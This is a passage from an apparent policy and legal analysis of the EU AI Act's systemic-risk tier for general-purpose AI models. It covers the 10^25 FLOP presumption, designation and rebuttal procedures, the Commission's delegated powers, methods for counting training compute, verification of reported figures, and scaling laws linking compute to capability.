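- the quality or size of its training data, measured for example in tokens, the fragments into which developers split text
- the compute used for training, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, duration or energy consumption of the training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind, and special types of data such as biological sequences
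- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it performs without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
- whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Commission must presume once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
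- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, and in recital 111 the lawmakers call for "an overall assessment". The figure of 10,000 business users therefore has much less force than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, and the model is in the upper tier unless the Commission agrees otherwise. Article 52 doesn't require a provider to report that it has 10,000 business users. Reaching that number satisfies one of seven criteria and has no effect until the Commission decides to look at the model.

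The Act is less clear on whether the Commission could designate a model purely because many people use it. The definition in Article 3(65) suggests it could not, because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. But Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to capability. In its late-2024 answers, the Commission likewise wrote that models below the state of the art might pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it use tools or work through long tasks.) The Commission's reading is probably the stronger one, because the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would otherwise add nothing. Still, the provider of a widely used model without high-impact capabilities would have a reasonable case to bring before the EU's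 Court of Justice.

The duties of a designated provider begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. But if the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to submit a required notification, then according to the Commission's guidelines, the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Article 52(4) once six months have passed. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but need not reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

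Article 52 has no similar procedure for models that entered the upper tier through the presumption. Their providers can present arguments "with" the notification, when the model may still be one of the best. Three years later the model may be ordinary, but the provider has no stated right to ask for a new decision. This is an odd gap in a law that defines the tier by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission could reduce it by raising the threshold, although the Act doesn't specify how a higher threshold would affect models already above the old one.

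### Two hypothetical models

A company might plan to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on text in the smaller European languages. It might expect the model to translate and summarise well but to fall far behind the leading models in mathematics, science and programming.

If the run lasts 60 days at a steady pace, the model will cross the threshold on day 30. The company knows this from its plan, so its two weeks to notify begin as soon as the plan is firm, probably before training starts. It can send forecasts with its notification, made by training much smaller versions of the model and extrapolating from their scores. It has to argue mostly from forecasts because the finished model, which would provide the best evidence, doesn't exist yet.

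The company's rebuttal has a good chance because its compute is only twice the threshold and the gap in ability is large. But if the Commission takes until day 100 to agree, the company will have had the upper tier's duties for 70 days. It must notify the Commission again if later training makes the model strong at mathematics. Even after accepting the rebuttal, the Commission could still designate the model on the basis of reach if thousands of businesses adopt it.

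A company might train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and find that it matches the best models in the world on most tests. The presumption would not apply, but the model would still have high-impact capabilities in the ordinary meaning of Article 3(64), which is enough to put it in the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a). On a literal reading of Article 52(1), the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, as if it had crossed the threshold.

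The European Commission takes a different view. It writes in a footnote to its guidelines that, until a delegated act adds other criteria, a company must notify the Commission only if it crosses the threshold or modifies, with enough additional compute, a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The company in this example has done neither, so it can release the model without telling the Commission.

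This reading is more lenient towards providers than the text of Article 52(1), but it is practical because, without official benchmarks, a company could not be sure that its model counted as one of the most advanced, and a fine for guessing wrong would be harsh. The reading is hard to reconcile with another passage of the guidelines, which puts a model in the upper tier as soon as it meets either condition of Article 51(1). Under that passage, the company could be subject to the upper tier's duties without having to report this. The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

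The AI Office would have to discover the model through its own monitoring or an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission could then designate it, relying mainly on its benchmark results, and the duties would clearly apply from the day the company learned of the decision. Until then, the company with the leading model could operate for months without the scrutiny that the company with the modest one faced halfway through training. Because the procedure is slower for models below the threshold, it works well only if few leading models fall there.

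In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that it said had cost far less than rival models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could designate models on the basis of capabilities. The law firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek's model, regardless of its training compute.

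### Designations and rebuttals so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it current while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's main page for providers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment through a secure online platform. The page does not contain such a list or name any designated model or accepted rebuttal.

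The same is true of the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which describes the year before enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission writes that the AI Office had received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It calls these talks its first tool of choice and says they will continue.

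Providers may have submitted rebuttals, and some may have succeeded, without the public knowing, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on them. A designation would be harder to miss, because the model ought to appear on the public list. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent additional questions to the companies in the upper tier in August 2026, so it clearly has a working idea of which companies those are. Without the list, though, a business that builds on a model cannot easily check whether the model is in the upper tier, and researchers cannot see how well the compute threshold matches the Commission's view of the frontier.

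### What the Commission can change

Changing the Act generally requires the legislative procedure, but the Commission may adapt certain parts itself (European Commission, 2025). Two of its powers to do so concern how models are classified.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The reference to paragraph 1 is puzzling, because that paragraph contains no figure. It may be a drafting slip, or lawmakers may have seen high-impact capabilities as a kind of threshold, which the Commission could make more precise by attaching a test score.

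The word "shall" in Article 51(3) suggests a duty, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the article gives no date and no measure of necessity, so the Commission largely decides for itself when the duty arises. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for the threshold. According to LexisNexis, the internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

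Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria" in it. The Commission could certainly raise the figure of 10,000 business users, or set a number of end-users above which it presumes wide reach. It is doubtful whether it could add an entirely new criterion, because lawmakers expressly allowed it to add and remove entries in the list of high-risk uses but did not use those words here. This restriction may make little difference in practice, because the existing criteria are broad. For instance, almost any new test of capability could fit under the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations.

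Neither power covers the definitions in Article 3, so the Commission could not use a delegated act to replace "the most advanced models" with a fixed level of danger. It also could not alter the duties in Article 55 or give providers more than two weeks to notify.

The European Commission cannot use other documents in place of a delegated act to change the test. In 2024 it ruled out using the code of practice to update the threshold or the criteria for systemic risk. Its guidelines can explain how it will apply the test but cannot change the test. They also contain another compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission chose that figure itself, and because the figure is not in the Act, the Commission can revise it by issuing new guidelines.

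### The delegated-act procedure

The AI Office monitors the technology and prepares any change to the test, but the Commission adopts the act that makes the change. In recital 111, the lawmakers ask the office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. The Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has also studied how to classify models.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97*, an unofficial copy that shows the 2026 amendments, sets out what happens next. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Once it has adopted the act, it sends it to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either institution then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If one of them objects, the act does not enter into force. If both say early that they will not object,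 it can enter into force sooner.

If the Commission adopted a new threshold and sent it to the Parliament and the Council on 1 February 2027, the objection period would normally end around 1 May, or around 1 August with an extension. The AI Office would also need months beforehand to gather evidence and consult. The Parliament and the Council can only accept or block the act as a whole. A government that preferred 10^26 FLOP to the Commission's 5 × 10^25 would have to argue for it during the consultation, or persuade enough others to object and hope for a better proposal.

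The Commission holds these powers for five years from 1 August 2024, and it must report on how it has used them by about November 2028, nine months before that period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke them at any time, although acts already in force would remain valid. If the Parliament did so, the Commission could no longer change the threshold, but the existing number would stay until a new law changed it.

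### Could a delegated act remove compute from the test?

The smallest change would be to replace the number in Article 51(2), which the Commission clearly has the power to do. The Commission believes it can also add thresholds. It could, for instance, presume high-impact capabilities in any model that exceeds either 10^25 FLOP or a certain score on a set of benchmarks. That rule would cover the hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without a separate decision, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

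The Commission would find it harder to justify applying the presumption only to models that exceed both the compute threshold and a benchmark score. This change would spare the company with the modest multilingual model a rebuttal. But it would also narrow a presumption that lawmakers based on compute alone, so an opponent could argue that the Commission had rewritten the rule instead of amending a threshold. The Commission could reply that Article 51(3) allows it both to amend thresholds and to supplement them with benchmarks, and that the change would bring the presumption closer to the definition. This seems a reasonable use of the power, though its legal validity is not certain.

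Removing compute entirely would be harder to defend. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, with the stated aim that "these thresholds" reflect the state of the art. This wording implies that the thresholds will continue to exist. The lawmakers wrote in recital 111 that the compute threshold should be "adjusted over time" and "supplemented with benchmarks", and did not mention replacing it. In addition, delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and a court might well regard the compute threshold as essential because it is the only automatic trigger for the upper tier.

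The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital. Lawmakers wrote there that compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. If compute stopped predicting either, requiring it to stay in the test would defeat the purpose of the power to amend. On this view, the essential element is the capability test in Article 51(1)(a), and compute is a temporary way of applying it.

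That argument has some force, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, and the wording of Article 51(3) favours the narrower view. The Commission could come close to removing the compute threshold by raising it so high that no model would reach it for years, and rely on benchmarks instead. But it would have to show that the new threshold reflected the state of the art, which would be difficult if it was far above any existing model. To remove the threshold formally, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to Article 51, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt.

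## How training compute is counted as hardware changes

The Act sets its threshold in FLOP but doesn't specify how to count them. Developers usually estimate the total from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains both methods. The JRC published the study without endorsing its conclusions.

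### Two ways to estimate the total

The estimate from the design needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or about four more operations. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in a "dense" model is all of them. Tokens count each time the model reads them. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, 61 billion tokens read 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

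Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's result is about 6% too low. The gap is small because about 95% of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, and only 5% used texts of 131,000. If developers began to train mainly on very long texts, they would need the detailed calculation.

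The estimate from the hardware multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider can calculate each period separately and add up the results. Utilisation is usually less certain than the number of chips, their peak speed or the training time. It typically lies between 20% and 60% for language models, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates could still misestimate the total compute by a factor of two or more.

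For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues would therefore require providers to calculate both and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. In an annex they recommend the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. The choice makes little difference, because when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times.

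The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore belong to a model on either side of the 10^25 threshold. A provider with estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 could report the lower one in good faith, and it would be within the margin even if the higher one were right. A model reported at 5 × 10^25 would be above the threshold even with a 30% error.

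Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It is simple, captures the computation whatever the training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't show what each operation was for, which becomes a problem if the rules exclude some of them. For example, chips that are short of memory may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, but an estimate based on how busy the chips were includes it unless the developer subtracts it.

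### What "cumulative" includes

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Under recital 111, this covers whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

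The Commission takes from this a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues start from a narrower rule. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training material specific to the model in its current state. The results differ mainly for synthetic data and combined models:

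| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | Does not count | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating other synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
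| Training a separate model that scores answers | Does not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Experiments that developers abandon | Does not count | Does not count |
| Merging the weights of several models | Counts the training behind all the combined weights | Counts a shared base once, plus each model's own further training |
| Building one sparse model out of several existing models | Counts the training behind all the weights | Counts only the model with the most compute |

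Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can raise a model's total more than fivefold. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. Training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so producing the data takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

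Under the Commission's rule, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the company generates 20 trillion tokens and discards the worse half, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10^25, because the discarded text also counts. Under the JRC authors' rule, the total is 1.8 × 10^24 in both cases. The Commission's total would apparently also fall to 1.8 × 10^24 if the company made the dataset public.

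Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data, but they give several reasons for leaving it out of the count. A company can store the data and use it for many models, so it is unclear which model the computation belongs to. One developer may keep a tenth of the samples it generates and another a hundredth, so the same amount of text can represent very different amounts of computation. Auditors can't reliably tell synthetic text from human writing, let alone identify the model that generated it. They also want a company that generates its own data to have the same count as one that buys it.

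These difficulties are real, but lawmakers listed synthetic data in a recital as something that counts, so the law is hard to interpret as excluding it. The Commission's rule is therefore the safer reading. Its exemption for public data is sensible for developers who download a dataset without knowing where it came from, but less so for the company that generated the data, since publishing the data does not change the model.

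Both rules count the computation a model uses to generate its own training data. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. The games depended on the program's current skill and would have been of little use to another program, so generating them counts even under the narrower rule. Language models that learn by attempting problems and having software check their answers generate training data in a similar way.

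Other steps use far less compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that a round of training on human-style preferences for Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly a hundred thousand times less than the original training. They would excuse providers from tracking minor steps in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

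### Models that reuse other models

Before the guidelines, it was unclear how the Act treated a model built using another model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that developers could stay below a threshold by reusing earlier models. They proposed that regulators account for up to a tenfold reduction in compute from such reuse when calculating a model's total.

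The Commission did not adopt a multiplier. When a model is distilled, meaning it learns from a stronger model's outputs, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count, but the compute used to generate the outputs does, unless the data is public. If a developer instead starts from another model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts in full. This closes much of another gap that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, where a developer trains a model below the threshold and then adds parameters to it.

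The table's last row shows the largest disagreement about combined models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into one sparse model, Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 FLOP because, they reason, joining models mostly makes use of abilities they already have. The Commission's rule gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that their approach could let a developer hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of this. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit and closer to the ordinary meaning of "cumulative".

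A provider may also shrink its own model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one. This fits the Commission's view that everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model. It is less clear how the guidelines apply if the provider distils its model into a new one that starts from random weights and has its own pre-training run.

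### The 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule

The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose only if the model can also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

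Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was ten times lower than the final one and that the requirement about outputs was new. The Commission explained that some of its earlier examples were unrepresentative because they were research models from non-commercial groups. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing well.

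For this test, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the systemic-risk threshold it counts the cumulative total. The hypothetical model trained on synthetic data would therefore have a compute figure of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the test and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose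 model.

The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow less modification of large models than of small ones. The choice of one third is harder to justify, because the Commission gives no experiment or data to support it. For the similar American threshold in force at the time, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because they found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% at roughly that level. Their proposal was about what to add to the total, while the Commission's rule determines who is responsible for the resulting model, so the two figures needn't match.

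The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. The second company is not normally the provider of the modified model, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company did not make the modification. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notification of such models once the combined training compute is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The Commission could reach the same result by treating the one-third figure as only indicative, as its guidelines describe it.

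### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a floating-point number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but each halving of the length typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. The European Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so the same number of operations gives the same count in a shorter format but typically takes less chip time. A cluster that needs 18 days to perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic could do it in about nine days with 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation.

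Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so the number format barely changes what the count means. It does make the count harder to verify, because the same chips running for the same time may have performed 10^25 operations or twice as many, depending on the format. When one chip handles several jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format for all of them, which may overstate the total.

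Some experimental models go much further and store each parameter in a single bit. Multiplying by such a parameter is trivial, so the chip mostly adds. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design formula could fall to as little as 0.16. For a model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, this would reduce the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold.

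That coefficient should not be used for the Act, because it measures energy, not operations. The paper takes published estimates of the energy needed for a multiplication and an addition, 7.66 picojoules in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 in a one-bit model, and divides 6 by their ratio of about 38. But an operation counts the same however little energy it uses, so removing every multiplication would leave the additions and cut the count by about half, not by 97%. A footnote describes the formula as one for inference. In the same passage, the paper recommends counting the operations a model actually performs, which is the better rule.

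One-bit models expose a weakness in the Act. Article 3(67) covers only operations that involve floating-point numbers, and a developer might one day do much of its training with integers instead, which could lower the official count without reducing the amount of work. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, avoided this problem because it applied to "integer or floating-point operations".

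### Sparse models

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the most common design, called a mixture of experts, the model contains many smaller networks and sends each token to a few of them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the parameters used for each token, but 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times too much, if it counts all of them.

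The Commission's guidelines give a short formula that uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. For other designs, the provider must calculate the operations per token, which gives the same result as counting only active parameters. A sparse model therefore has a lower count than a dense model of the same size. Sparsity also changes what the count indicates, since a sparse model can have many more parameters than a dense one trained with the same FLOP.

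Figures from the design method are difficult for outsiders to check, because developers often keep the number of active parameters secret. The hardware method mostly avoids this problem, because chips don't spend time on networks that a token never reaches. The exception is chips that speed up calculations by skipping zeros within small blocks of parameters. These chips have a different peak speed in that mode, so the estimate has to use the peak speed for the mode used in training.

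### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs have traditionally used chips in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Developers are now learning to divide a run among several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay apparently from late 2024, argues that this could make compute thresholds unworkable, because there are many ways to divide a large number of operations.

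The essay argues that spreading training across several sites makes the total compute easier to hide. Its main example is a rule that would make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. A developer could avoid the check by renting a smaller amount from each of several companies. This wouldn't lower the total under the AI Act, because the provider must add up the operations from every site, and the sum means the same as if all the chips had been in one building.

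How much this matters depends on how large such runs can become. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A dense model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly eleven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Large companies that link their own data centres can do far bigger runs, but they have complete records of them. A regulator would have more difficulty with a developer that rents compute from many suppliers, none of which can see the whole run.

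### Training with no clear end

The formulas are easiest to apply to a training run with a definite start and end, but many developers now keep updating a model after release. The Commission therefore starts the count at the large pre-training run and treats everything the same provider later develops from it as part of the same model. A provider that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and then 1.2 × 10^24 for an update every six months would cross the threshold with the third update.

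This fits awkwardly with recital 111, which refers to work done "prior to deployment". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude any training after the first release. But each updated version is deployed after the training that produced it, so the Commission's reading is defensible. It also prevents a provider from releasing an early version just to stop the count.

With continuous training, the total therefore describes a family of versions instead of a single product, and it can only rise. In an FAQ, the European Commission says it chose this approach for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good way to tell an important modification from a minor one. A model that a company markets as new may legally be an old one, and outsiders may need unpublished technical details to know. If a version released today descends from an old enough model, its provider may have until August 2027 to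 comply.

The point at which a provider should report that it will cross the threshold is also less clear. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider report when it commits to a programme of updates that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. That would give the AI Office earlier warning than waiting for the update that takes the total over the threshold.

### Computation on another company's hardware

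Developers who rent chips can count their operations almost as easily as developers who own them, because they know how many chips they used and for how long. Counting is harder when they pay another company to run its own model for them, for example to generate training data, because they see the output text but usually not the model's size or the hardware it runs on.

In principle, the count stays the same. The Commission includes this computation if the data is not public, no matter who owns the chips. But the developer may have no good way to measure it. In the earlier example, 8 × 10^24 of the 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP came from the larger model, assuming it had 400 billion active parameters. If the true figure were 200 billion, the total would be 5.8 × 10^24. If it were 800 billion, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25. Either error would far exceed the 30% margin, and a developer acting honestly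 could misjudge whether its model is above the threshold.

One dataset can involve many such models. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers made using 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The Commission could help by asking companies that sell access to large models to disclose the approximate number of operations per token. The companies might well resist, because this would reveal something about the model's design.

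### Checking the reported figures

Regulators rely mostly on figures that developers report. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has established an independent technical way to verify these figures. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to use its formal powers when its technical dialogues with providers are not enough.

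The easiest check is to compare a provider's two estimates. The Commission can demand the numbers behind both, and it can make a third from the energy consumption that providers must document. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation. However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would not stand out. The comparison also fails if someone has falsified all the numbers consistently. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute is also suspicious, but this would justify only a closer look, because its developer may have found a more efficient method.

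Cloud companies hold better evidence, because their billing records already show which chips a customer used, how many and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable for oversight today. The records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. They don't cover developers that own their hardware, and no single company's records show all of a run divided among several suppliers.

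The EU also has limited access to such records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission power to demand data from cloud companies. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support the figures they report. This could work well for an honest provider near the threshold, but it would be less convincing where the provider and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

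To find training runs that nobody reported, regulators could start with a list of large clusters, since few organisations have enough chips. The revoked American order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about three days, so the list would include most places where a developer could quickly train a model above the threshold. Meters built into the chips could eventually measure compute directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

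Until then, employees may be the best source on concealment, because they can know about a hidden training run or a false utilisation figure that comparing documents would not reveal. The Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous reporting channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies, but leave open whether the existing protections are strong enough.

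## How closely training compute tracks capability

An accurate count of training compute helps the AI Office only if compute is related to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for this relationship in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heim later co-wrote the JRC study, which relies on much of the same reasoning.

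### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their main reason, which they admit is their most controversial, is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. People can misuse these models for more dangerous purposes, and more people rely on them, so their failures can have worse consequences.

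The other reasons for using compute are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator can require precautions against theft during training. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without weakening the model much, but it can't cut training compute without losing capability if its methods stay the same.

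Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for a high-end chip and excluding salaries. Most university groups and young start-ups can't spend that much on one run, so they stay below the threshold without having to prove anything. This protection weakens over time because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

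The paper calls training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is related to a model's prediction error, the error to its capabilities, and the capabilities to risk, but each relationship is imperfect, and the imperfections add up. In an invented example, if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors in the three relationships were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

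Heim and Koessler therefore want training compute to trigger scrutiny, meaning notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The findings should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A regulator may require a few precautions at the start, but should let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary. In general, they argue, the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties should be. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and do a full risk assessment only if it does.

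They find the AI Act largely consistent with this, and they are right about most of the upper tier's duties. A provider must evaluate its model and assess the risks before anyone can say what it should mitigate. They also accept precautions like the duty to protect the model from theft, which applies whatever the evaluations find. The Act is less consistent with their view when a precaution turns out to be unnecessary, because a provider whose model entered the tier through the presumption has no stated right to a new decision.

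### Scaling laws

In pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers measure its error, called loss, by averaging −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity expresses the same information on a different scale, as e raised to the loss. This model's perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options.

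When researchers train models of many sizes by the same method and plot their loss against compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve. They call such curves scaling laws. A common form is:

loss ≈ E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and E is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Researchers estimate E, a and b from their experiments. If b is 0.15, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 30%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by half.

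Returns to training compute therefore diminish steeply. A twofold difference in compute changes the removable error by only about 10%, so the rough counting methods do less harm than they might seem to, even if a provider's count is off by a factor of two. It also means that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is barely weaker than one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, though the presumption applies only to the second.

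A scaling law also holds only for the training method it was derived from. A better architecture or better data shifts the curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Heim and Koessler add that the published laws concern pre-training and so would leave out later training, which the Act counts.

The pattern also holds outside controlled experiments, even though commercial models come from many developers with different methods. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI chart that plots the loss of 231 language models against their publication date and training compute. In the chart, models trained with more compute clearly tend to predict text better.

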